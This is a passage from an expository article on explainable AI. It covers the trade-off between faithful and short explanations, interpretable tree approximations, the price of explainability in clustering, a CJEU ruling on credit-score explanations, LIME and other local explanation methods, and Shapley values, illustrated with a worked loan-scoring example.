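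For example, suppose a company's chatbot can recite the internal telephone directory, whose numbers follow no pattern and take up 10,000 bits. The chatbot gives the correct directory a probability close to 1, so the first term is close to zero. A completely faithful explanation therefore has to contain the directory and needs nearly 10,000 bits.

The inequality does not show that a simple explanation of a yes/no decision must be wrong. A program a few bits long can print "yes" or "no" whatever the input is, so the right-hand side is at most a constant. Whether the bank uses 500 trees or 5 million, the inequality still allows a completely faithful explanation of any one decision to be very short.

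Treating the repayment records of 10,000 borrowers as one long output doesn't necessarily help. If repayment follows a short rule, the records have a short description. If it depends on chance, their description is long, but no model can predict them well, so the first term grows along with the right-hand side. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that randomness alone puts no lower limit on the length of an explanation. The inequality is informative when outputs are long and have no short description, but the AI still predicts them, as with the directory.

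The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful ones to future work. In their appendix, they prove that an arbitrarily complex probability distribution can be so close to a simple one that the simple one predicts almost equally well, so a small loss of faithfulness can allow a much simpler explanation. They construct the complex distribution by moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that has a very long description, much like the bank's table of tiny random amounts.

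Suzuki and Wang conclude that those who govern AI should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful, and that researchers should explain only the behaviour that matters for each application. This is sensible advice for chatbots, but an explanation that isn't completely faithful can still contain nothing false. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the theorem rules out a short explanation that is the whole truth, but allows one that is nothing but the truth. For example, "This chatbot can recite the directory" is true and far shorter than the directory.

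### Short programs and readable ones

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to represent the least mental effort needed to understand a function. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an explanation has to be short to be readable, and they support this with figures on reading speed. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, or about 14 years of reading. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

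A short program may still be unreadable. A few lines of code can scramble their input like a cipher, so that nobody could predict the output without running them. Program length also doesn't measure running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. Some models may therefore have a short, exact equivalent that doesn't help readers understand them, in which case the conflict between soundness and explainability is worse than these theorems show.

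A model can also be easy to understand even though the shortest program for it is long. Suppose a model approves everyone whose income exceeds a threshold with a thousand arbitrary decimal places. Its shortest program is long because it has to specify every digit, but a reader can round the threshold to the nearest penny and understand the model for any practical purpose.

### When one small tree is enough

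Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, measure size in a way that is closer to what people read. They ask how well decision trees can approximate a yes/no function, which they call a concept. A tree may ask only questions from a fixed family, such as "is income above t?" for any t. Its size is its depth, and its error is the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from some distribution. For any concept and any suitable family of questions, Bressan and colleagues prove that exactly one of the following is true:

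- Trees cannot approximate the concept. For some distribution of inputs, the error stays above a fixed level however large the tree is.
- Trees can approximate the concept to any accuracy, but no general bound on depth in terms of accuracy holds for all distributions.
- There is a single depth at which, for every distribution and every level of accuracy, some tree is accurate enough.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate this with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The concept is "yes" inside a disc of radius 1 and "no" outside it. A tree that can test only horizontal position must give the same answer at the centre of the disc and at a point directly above it, outside the disc. If half of the inputs are at each point, every such tree is wrong half the time.

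A tree that can split along any straight line does better, because it can enclose the disc in a polygon with as many sides as necessary. But the closer the inputs lie to the edge of the disc, the more sides the polygon needs, so no fixed depth is enough for every distribution.

Now suppose that no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the disc. A polygon drawn around the disc within this ring classifies every input correctly, however the inputs are spread elsewhere. For a ring 0.1 wide, eight sides are enough, so the tree needs at most eight questions. A ring 0.01 wide needs 23 sides, and one 0.001 wide needs 71.

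Bressan and colleagues show that if the tree depth needed to approximate a yes/no concept has any bound that holds for every distribution, then it also has a constant bound, which does not grow as the required accuracy rises. In the x² example, by contrast, each gain in R² needed more pieces.

The proof depends on whether, at some depth, decision trees can beat a coin toss by a fixed margin on every distribution. If no such depth exists, then every depth has a distribution on which its trees fail to achieve that margin, and a suitable mixture of these distributions is a counterexample to any proposed bound.

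If there is such a depth, a theorem from game theory implies that there is a weighted collection of trees of that depth in which, for every input, the trees with the right answer outweigh those with the wrong one. A limited number of trees drawn from the collection preserves this majority. One larger tree can then run the drawn trees in turn and give the majority answer. The number of trees depends on the margin and the family of questions but not on the accuracy required, so the depth of the larger tree is constant.

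The result requires the family of questions to have a finite *VC dimension*, which roughly means that its questions cannot sort arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way. Thresholds and straight lines meet this condition. For families with an infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of one over the error. Even when the depth is constant, different levels of accuracy may require different trees. Bressan and colleagues also do not consider how to find the trees.

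The theorem does not guarantee that a constant depth is small enough for anyone to read. The bank's yes/no decisions already come from threshold questions, so a single tree could run through the questions of all 500 trees in turn, average the results and compare the average with 0.6. This tree would match the model exactly on every input, which puts the loan model in the most favourable of the three categories, where the trade-off between depth and accuracy is guaranteed to end at some depth. But if each of the 500 trees is six questions deep, the combined tree is up to 3,000 questions deep.

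### The price of explainability in clustering

Research on clustering gives more definite figures. A clustering algorithm sorts data into k groups. For example, a bank might divide its customers into ten groups. The *k-medians* method chooses k centres to minimise the total distance from each customer to the nearest centre, while *k-means* minimises the total squared distance. The boundaries between groups are hard to describe because they usually depend on several features at once.

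Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, studied clusterings in which a small decision tree defines the groups instead. The tree has k end points, one for each group, and each question compares one feature with a threshold. *Impossibility of Depth Reduction in Explainable Clustering* (2023) formally defines the *price of explainability* as the cost of the best clustering of this kind divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind. A price of 2 means that the total distance, or total squared distance, doubles.

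*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) proved the tightest known bounds on the price of explainability for k-medians and the best known upper bound for k-means. *SpEx* (2025) still lists these bounds as the best known.

| | Price on any dataset is at most | Price on some datasets is at least |
|---|---|---|
| k-medians | 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)) | about ln k |
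| k-means | of the order of k ln ln k | of the order of k |

For k-medians, the upper limit is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. A simple random procedure achieves this limit on average. It starts from the best centres, draws thresholds at random and keeps those that separate centres not yet separated. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that Algorithmist, a research agent built on language models, proved that a method without randomness can match the limit when the number of groups or the number of features is fixed. Finding the best tree for a given dataset is harder. Gupta and colleagues show that, under standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor much smaller than ln k of the best tree's cost, where k is the number of groups.

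The price depends on which tests the tree may use. The boundary between two k-means groups is the set of points halfway between their centres, so a tree that could test which of two centres a customer is closer to would reproduce the original groups exactly, with at most k − 1 tests per customer. *SpEx* notes that researchers have used extended trees to capture any k-means clustering at no price, but that the result is arguably less explainable. In this example, a reader would have to compare each customer with two centres on every feature at once. Restricting the tree further can raise the price. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a dataset on which the price has no limit unless the number of features in the tree grows in proportion to k.

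These limits apply to the worst datasets, and the price can be as low as 1 when single features separate the groups cleanly. The price measures the quality of the groups, not how closely the tree agrees with the original clustering, so a tree might move many customers into different groups while hardly changing the total distance. If the bank adopts the tree as its clustering, the tree describes the bank's groups perfectly, and the only loss is that the groups are less compact. The price of explainability is therefore more relevant to the dispute about accuracy and interpretability than to the trade-off between soundness and explainability.

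### Can a law demand the impossible?

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. Rao argues that unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex, so some will be too complex for a person to understand. Any explanation of these models that is simple enough for a person must contain some error, and Rao adds that this error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex.

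That last step does not follow. Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output. For a score that can take any value from 0 to 1, this limit is zero. For a yes/no decision, it is one wrong answer on one input, however complex the model is. The bank's table of tiny random amounts is a counterexample, because it can make the model arbitrarily complex while a three-line rule remains accurate to within 0.0001.

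A narrower claim by Rao does hold. If explaining a model to within an error of δ takes more than k bits, no explanation of that model can satisfy a rule that limits length to k bits and error to δ. Rao suggests that several existing rules may conflict with mathematics in this way, including Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency" from high-risk systems. But "sufficient" does not set a maximum error or require an account of everything the system does.

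The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her creditworthiness as too low. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told her the score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but an Austrian court found this information insufficient.

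Another Austrian court had to decide what the company must disclose, and it appointed an expert. The expert said the company should disclose at least the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the information. All this might fit on a few pages for a points table, but the formula for the bank's 500 trees would alone have 30,000 end points.

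The CJEU ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

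The ruling requires both soundness and explainability. "Actually applied" excludes a surrogate that reproduces the scores from postcode when the model uses income, and "concise" excludes the model file. But the ruling does not require completeness, so the customer has no right to an explanation from which she could calculate everybody's score, the kind Rao's theorem is about.

The bank could meet a demand like this however complex its model is. For an applicant who scored 0.41, it could rerun the model with the missed payments removed and report that the score would have been 0.63. That statement is short and exactly true because it concerns only two inputs.

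The requirement for "principles" is harder to meet. One recalculated score is hardly a principle, and the more applicants a principle covers, the more likely it is that some of the 500 trees produce an exception. The ruling does not specify how general a principle must be. If a national court required short principles that hold for every applicant without exception, the bank might face the kind of impossible demand Rao describes.

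## Do explanations of single predictions avoid the trade-off?

An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know about one decision, so a local explanation may be enough. It seems to avoid the trade-off, because a model that is complicated as a whole can behave simply near a single input. Most local explanations rely on this and replace the model with a simple formula that has to fit only over a *neighbourhood*, which is a region or a weighted sample of inputs.

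### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known method of this kind. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input as a list of things a person can recognise, each present or absent. These are words for a text and patches of similar pixels for a photograph, even if the model itself uses a less readable representation. LIME then takes four steps.

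1. Perturb the input. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of the words, patches or facts switched off.
2. Query the model. Record its output, f(z), for each altered copy z.
3. Weight the copies by nearness. A copy at distance D from the original gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ, called the kernel width, controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.
4. Fit a sparse linear formula. Choose at most K features, then find the weights that bring the formula's outputs closest to the model's, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily.

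From a family G of allowed explanations, LIME chooses the g that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the model and π_x is the set of weights from step 3. The fidelity term, 𝓛, adds up the weighted squared gaps between the model and the explanation. The complexity term, Ω, penalises the size of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for formulas with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones, so their version looks for the best fit within that limit. The trade-off remains in the calculation, but it now applies to a small part of the model's behaviour.

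Suppose that only the missed payments and the low income matter for the applicant who scored 0.41. The bank switches a fact off by replacing it with the value for a typical borrower. With σ = 1.2, each fact switched off halves the weight.

| Missed payments | Low income | Weight | Model's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Off | Present | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
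| Present | Off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Off | Off | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 0.70, subtracts 0.19 for the missed payments and subtracts 0.09 for the low income. In the model, the two facts interact, so low income lowers the output by 0.12 when there are missed payments but by only 0.03 when there are none. The formula's 0.09 is a compromise between the two. Even for the applicant it explains, the formula's result of 0.42 isn't exact.

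An approximate explanation can still reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test posts. For one post, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader could see from the explanation, but not from the accuracy figure, that the classifier depended on message headers.

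Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two ways in which LIME can fail. A list of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't in any particular patch. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it there. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

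### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

The tangent to the model x² at x = 0.5 is the line x − 1/4, and its error at any x is (x − 0.5)². Within 0.1 of x = 0.5, the line is off by at most 0.01. At x = −1, the line gives −1.25 and the model gives 1, an error of 2.25, and the line slopes up where the model slopes down. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 everywhere from −1 to 1 would take ten tangents.

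A local explanation matches the model more closely by covering fewer cases, which makes it less complete but not necessarily less sound. This does no harm if readers know where the explanation stops applying. But LIME outputs a list of weights without showing which other cases they cover, so an applicant can't tell whether the same weights apply to a similar applicant with twice the income.

Widening the neighbourhood makes an explanation apply to more people but usually makes it fit worse. Suppose that the inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s around a point c. The R² of the best line for x² is then

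$$R^2 = \frac{2c^2}{2c^2 + s^2}$$

At c = 0.5, R² falls from 0.98 when s is 0.1 to 0.67 when s is 0.5 and 0.33 when s is 1. At c = 0, R² is 0 at every width s. Even so, the best line's average squared error is only 0.0002 when s is 0.1, because the output hardly changes over that narrow range.

Narrowing the neighbourhood too far creates a different problem. The loan model consists of yes/no questions, so its score changes only when an applicant crosses one of the thresholds. In a small enough neighbourhood nobody crosses any, so the score is constant and the faithful explanation is that no feature has any effect. This is true but useless to someone who wants a loan. A useful explanation has to cover applicants who got a different result, and the answers to many of the questions are different for them.

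Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, analysed what happens to a collection of local explanations as the neighbourhoods shrink. They define a *disjointedness factor*, ρ, which reflects how many separate pieces the neighbourhoods effectively divide the data into. For m inputs, ρ is 1 if they all share one neighbourhood and √m if no two neighbourhoods overlap. In a simple case where each neighbourhood contains a fraction p of the data, ρ is 1/√p, so neighbourhoods that each contain a quarter of the bank's applicants give a ρ of 2, and neighbourhoods of 1% give a ρ of 10.

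Li and colleagues prove that the explanations' average error on new inputs is at most their error on the inputs used to build them, plus a term that grows with ρ. Smaller neighbourhoods reduce the error on the inputs used but raise the added term, because each explanation uses fewer examples. On standard regression datasets, they found that they could widen neighbourhoods enough to keep ρ well below its maximum without losing much fit.

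The theorem applies to methods that build every explanation from one shared sample of real data. LIME can query the model on as many altered copies of an input as it needs, so it doesn't run short of examples in the same way. But when each explanation covers less, anyone who wants to understand more than one decision still has to read more of them.

Li and colleagues also question the common practice of generating neighbourhoods from random noise. Noise produces combinations of features that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and models often behave erratically on such inputs. A formula that fits these inputs well may fit real applicants worse. Li and colleagues therefore measure error only at real inputs, by checking how well explanations made for nearby points predict the model's output there.

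### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and one that estimates Shapley values, all fit a linear formula to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. A plain *gradient*, for example, is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input itself, so its neighbourhood shrinks to a point. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input with random noise added, which amounts to a linear fit over a bell-shaped neighbourhood.

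Han and colleagues use this common description to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. For a model f and a family G of simple functions, they define the distance

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x)$$

where ℓ is the error at input x. This is the worst error of the best function in the family, when that function has to cover all inputs. The theorem states that, however accurate an explanation from G is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

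The proof uses the input where the explanation's error is largest over all inputs. That error is at least d(f, G), because no function in the family has a smaller worst error. The other neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from the explained input to this worst input.

The straight line that approximates x² between −1 and 1 with the smallest possible largest error is flat at a height of 1/2. Its error is 1/2 at both ends and in the middle, so d is 1/2. The tangent at 0.5 is nearly exact close to that point, but its largest error in the neighbourhood from −1 to 0.5 is 2.25, well above the guaranteed minimum.

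The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The other neighbourhood can extend far beyond the inputs to which a reader would apply the explanation, and the guaranteed error may occur at just one input in it. If the model belongs to the simple family, d is zero and the theorem does not imply any error. The theorem does show that nobody can say which local explanation is best without first specifying which inputs it has to cover.

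An experiment by Han and colleagues illustrates the same point. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and used several methods to find the least important features for each of 100 predictions. They then altered those features, which should barely change the output if the method chose well. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME and other methods that switch features off or scale them down did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

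Methods can also give different numbers for a model that is already linear. If each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.01 to a score, the gradient for income is 0.01 per 1,000. For someone who earns 30,000, LIME gives income a value of 0.30 if it switches income off by setting it to zero. Both numbers are correct, but an applicant who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge the effect of a pay rise.

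Switching a feature on and off also tests only two of its values. Han and colleagues point out that this can completely hide the feature's effect when the output oscillates. For example, if the output is sin(πx), it is 0 both when the feature is on (x = 1) and when it is off (x = 0), so LIME gives the feature no weight, even though the output is 1 at x = 0.5.

### Linearizing part of a network

When a neural network classifies a photograph, its early layers turn pixels into intermediate features, such as the presence of certain textures, and its last layers turn those features into a score for each class. An explanation can keep the early layers unchanged and treat only the last ones as linear. Mucsányi and colleagues sort explanation methods by which part of the model each one treats as linear and for which inputs.

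| Part treated as linear | For which inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Those near one input | LIME, gradients |
| The last layers | All inputs | CAM |
| The last layers | Those near one input | Grad-CAM, TCAV |

CAM (class activation mapping) works on networks whose last step is a weighted sum. Such a network averages each intermediate feature over the whole image, multiplies the averages by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for a class such as "cat". Computing the same weighted sum at each position gives a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the score. The average of the map equals the network's score, apart from any constant the network adds, so this part of the explanation involves no approximation.

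Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks whose last layers are not linear by using the slope of those layers at the given image. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) uses the same kind of slope to test whether moving the intermediate features towards a concept chosen by a person, such as "striped", would raise the score for "zebra". It combines the results for every image of a class, so its explanation is fairly global even though each slope is local.

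Methods such as CAM and Grad-CAM can be more faithful than LIME because they have less to approximate, but they also explain less. A bright patch over a cat's ear shows that heavily weighted features responded there, but not what they responded to, because CAM leaves out how the early layers computed those features. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle how such methods compare with the others, since Han and colleagues place Grad-CAM outside their framework.

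Mucsányi and colleagues suggest trying to prove that any reasonable explanation method is linear in some way. Local explanations in the form of rules or small decision trees look like counterexamples.

### How well local explanations fit real models

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measured the fit of local explanations on eight tabular datasets. Each model was a neural network with four layers between input and output. The paper compared the usual linear formula with an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree, which replaces a tree's yes/no splits with gradual ones and then adjusts them to fit the model better. The figures below are average R² values for five of the datasets, measured on altered copies of the inputs.

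| Dataset | Linear formula | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Californian house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Over all eight datasets, the linear formula's average R² was about 0.51. In another experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers one at a time and found that the linear formula's R² often fell below 0.2 once the network had three or more. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which the average for a four-layer network was never below 0.24. The safer conclusion is that linear explanations fit some networks well and others badly, even near a single input.

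Some of the error comes from LIME's sampling rather than its linear formula. GLIME, a variant that keeps the linear formula but draws altered copies in proportion to their weights, had a higher R² on all eight datasets, including 0.83 for breast cancer. Drawing copies closer to the input may also have made its test easier. The R² that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define counts every altered copy equally, although LIME gives distant copies little weight when it fits the formula. A low R² may therefore partly reflect errors on distant copies, which the formula was hardly meant to cover.

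The neural decision tree had a higher R² than the linear formula on seven of the eight datasets, but it is harder to read. Its splits are gradual, so each input goes partly down both branches, and no single path from the top to an end point gives the exact output. Its explanations of the same prediction also varied more from run to run, especially for the handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos regard the tree as interpretable but did not test whether people can use it. Their results may be another case in which a more complex explanation has higher fidelity.

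A formula that fits well on average can still be wrong about the prediction it explains. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) prevents this with an anchoring constraint, which requires each formula to reproduce the model's output at the explained input. LIME has no such constraint, which is why its formula gave the applicant 0.42 instead of the model's 0.41. Anchoring that formula at 0.41 would raise its weighted squared error from 0.00090 to 0.00101, so LIME's version has the better fidelity score even though it is wrong about the applicant.

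Koriche and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on 16 datasets. They explained ten predictions from each dataset. With formulas of at most five features, LIME had a lower average error than their best anchored method on six of the eight datasets with yes/no outputs. The largest difference was 0.190 for LIME against 0.224 for the anchored method, and many differences were small compared with the variation between predictions. They attribute LIME's lower error to the fact that its explanation does not match the model's output at the explained input.

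The ranking reversed when Koriche and colleagues looked only at inputs to which the formula gives the same value as it gives the input being explained. On these inputs, the model's outputs stayed closer to its original output with anchored formulas than with LIME's. They also prove that, for an anchored formula, this gap is at most a fixed multiple of the average error over the neighbourhood. With five features, the multiple is 4.8 for the neighbourhoods in this comparison and 1.3 for much narrower ones.

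"Local" has a loose meaning in this experiment. Koriche and colleagues turned every feature into yes/no columns and made altered copies by flipping each column with a probability of 27%. In a census dataset with 42 columns, a typical copy differs from the real person in about 11. Because the columns flip independently, a copy can fall into two bands of the same feature at once, so some of the measured error concerns people who could not exist.

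An image classifier's gradient gives the exact slope of its function at the input, but people usually complain that it is hard to read because on a photograph it often looks like scattered dots. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this to ReLU, a common component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts sharp corners in the function. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce cleaner pictures, but these describe a smoother function than the network's own.

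Mehrpanah and colleagues define the *explanation gap* as the total squared difference between the gradients of the network and those of the smoother function. That function usually can't be written down, so they estimate the gap as the difference in graininess between each picture and the plain gradient. These are their averages over 1,000 images for a small image classifier, in the paper's units.

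| Method | ReLU network: graininess | ReLU network: gap | Smoother network: graininess | Smoother network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The trade-off in the figures for the ReLU network follows from how the gap is estimated. The gap is the difference in graininess between two pictures, so any method that makes the picture less grainy produces a gap by definition. Two equally grainy pictures have a gap of zero, even if they highlight entirely different parts of the image.

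The result for the smoother network is more informative. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained it with a rounded version of ReLU, and its plain gradients were about half as grainy, with no smoothing afterwards. Because the model itself had changed, the explanation became simpler without becoming less faithful. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, since the change has to be made before training.

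### Can five local explanations replace five hundred?

If every prediction needs its own explanation, nobody can read enough of them to understand a model. But neighbouring predictions often have similar explanations, so many may be redundant. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) presents a way to choose a few that can represent the rest. The method starts with a large set of local formulas, such as LIME's, and picks the one that best matches the model over the whole dataset. It then keeps adding whichever formula improves the match most until it has the number requested. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best possible choice would.

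Seppäläinen and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets, with models that included neural networks and collections of decision trees. On many of the datasets, five formulas matched the model on new data about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five formulas improved the match little.

In one test, four formulas replaced 500 explanations of a model that estimates whether a quark or a gluon produced a jet, a spray of particles created when protons collide. The formulas agreed with physical theory, for example that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons.

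This result is only weak evidence that five short formulas can serve as a global explanation and so avoid the trade-off. The five matched 500 local formulas, which may not have been very faithful to the model themselves. On a census dataset, a single linear formula for everybody had a lower error on new data than the full sets of local formulas did.

Seppäläinen and colleagues add that the single formula came within their error tolerance for only about 60% of the data used to build the explanations, while the local sets covered more. But this measure of coverage favours larger sets, because it counts an input as covered if *any* formula in the set comes close to the model's output. Five formulas that give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for every applicant would come within 0.1 of every possible loan score, so they would cover everyone without explaining any of the scores.

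The results on new data avoid this problem, because the method must then choose a formula without using the model's output. It finds the most similar input in the training data and uses the formula assigned to it. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has obvious limitations. Another drawback for readers is that the full explanation consists of five formulas plus a search through past cases, so an applicant could read all five formulas and still not know which one applies.

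The success of so few formulas is better evidence that some models are made up of simple pieces. Seppäläinen and colleagues built one of their datasets from four groups, each with a different linear formula, and their method closely recovered all four. Real models may also be well approximated by a few linear formulas, as x² is by a few straight lines. Such a model has a short approximate description, so a short explanation can be faithful to it without contradicting the trade-off.

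Whether people can use such a description depends on how easily they can tell where each piece begins and ends. In the trees that Herbinger and colleagues studied, the boundaries are defined by questions about the features, which a reader can answer. If a few such questions could sort the bank's applicants into five groups, the five formulas would be a readable account of the loan model. But if sorting them required searching through thousands of past applications, most of the complexity would have moved from the formulas into the sorting.

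## Do attribution scores with guaranteed properties avoid the trade-off?

For the applicant who scored 0.41, LIME's formula gave 0.42. Some attribution methods rule out such mismatches by design. They compare the applicant with a reference input, called the *baseline*, and give each feature a score. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\varphi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

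Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, d is the number of features, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. This is the *adding-up property*, also called efficiency, local accuracy or completeness.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

The best-known scores with this property come from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. The *Shapley value* of feature i is

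$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. (SHAP often averages over many baselines drawn from real data.) The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore the change in the output when that feature switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, averaged over every order of switching the features.

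In the LIME example, the model's score was 0.66 for the baseline (a typical borrower), 0.53 with the missed payments alone and 0.63 with the low income alone.

| Order | Change from missed payments | Change from low income |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Low income first | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.175 | −0.075 |

The two Shapley values add up to −0.25, exactly the difference between 0.66 and 0.41. This property is useful in practice because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output, according to *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions of risk during surgery.

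Shapley values also guarantee that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero, that two features with identical effects get equal scores, and that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) note in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that only Shapley values have all these properties and also add up.

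Calculating them can be slow because 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets. Fast exact algorithms exist for tree-based models like the bank's, but for other models, software usually estimates the values from a random sample of subsets. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, report that random sampling makes many popular attribution methods highly unstable. They offer statistical tests that guarantee, with high probability, that the highest-ranked features are the most important by the chosen measure.

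*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, also has the adding-up property. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change in output due to that feature's own movement:

$$\varphi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

The scores sum to the total change in the model's output because they account for every small change along the line. For the model x₁x₂, with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), the slope with respect to each feature at the point (t,t) is t. Its average along the line is ½, so each feature gets a score of ½. The method suits neural networks but not the bank's trees, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

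### What the total leaves open

Exact adding-up fixes only the total of the scores, so it does not guarantee perfect soundness, even though it leaves no part of the difference between the two outputs unexplained. Scores of −0.25 for missed payments and 0 for low income would add up just as well. The other properties of Shapley values determine one list of scores for each model, but many different models share the same list.

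The table below shows four models with two yes/no features, and the Shapley values of both features at input (1,1) with baseline (0,0).

| Model | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

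In the "exactly one" model, switching a feature on raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so each feature's average is 0. Someone who saw the two zeros would conclude that neither feature matters, although switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. In the "both" model, the first feature switched on leaves the output unchanged and the second raises it by 1, so each feature's average is ½. The additive model has the same scores, but at (1,0) it gives ½, while the "both" model gives 0.

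The same ambiguity could mislead the loan applicant. Suppose another model gives 0.43 with the missed payments alone and 0.53 with the low income alone, and otherwise agrees with the bank's. Its Shapley values are again −0.175 and −0.075. But an applicant with the low income and no missed payments, who scores 0.63 under the bank's model and gets the loan, would score 0.53 under the other model and be refused.

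The scores compress a great deal of information. A model with 20 on/off features has an output for each of 1,048,576 possible inputs, while the explanation has 21 numbers, one score per feature plus the baseline output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* reports that Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones.

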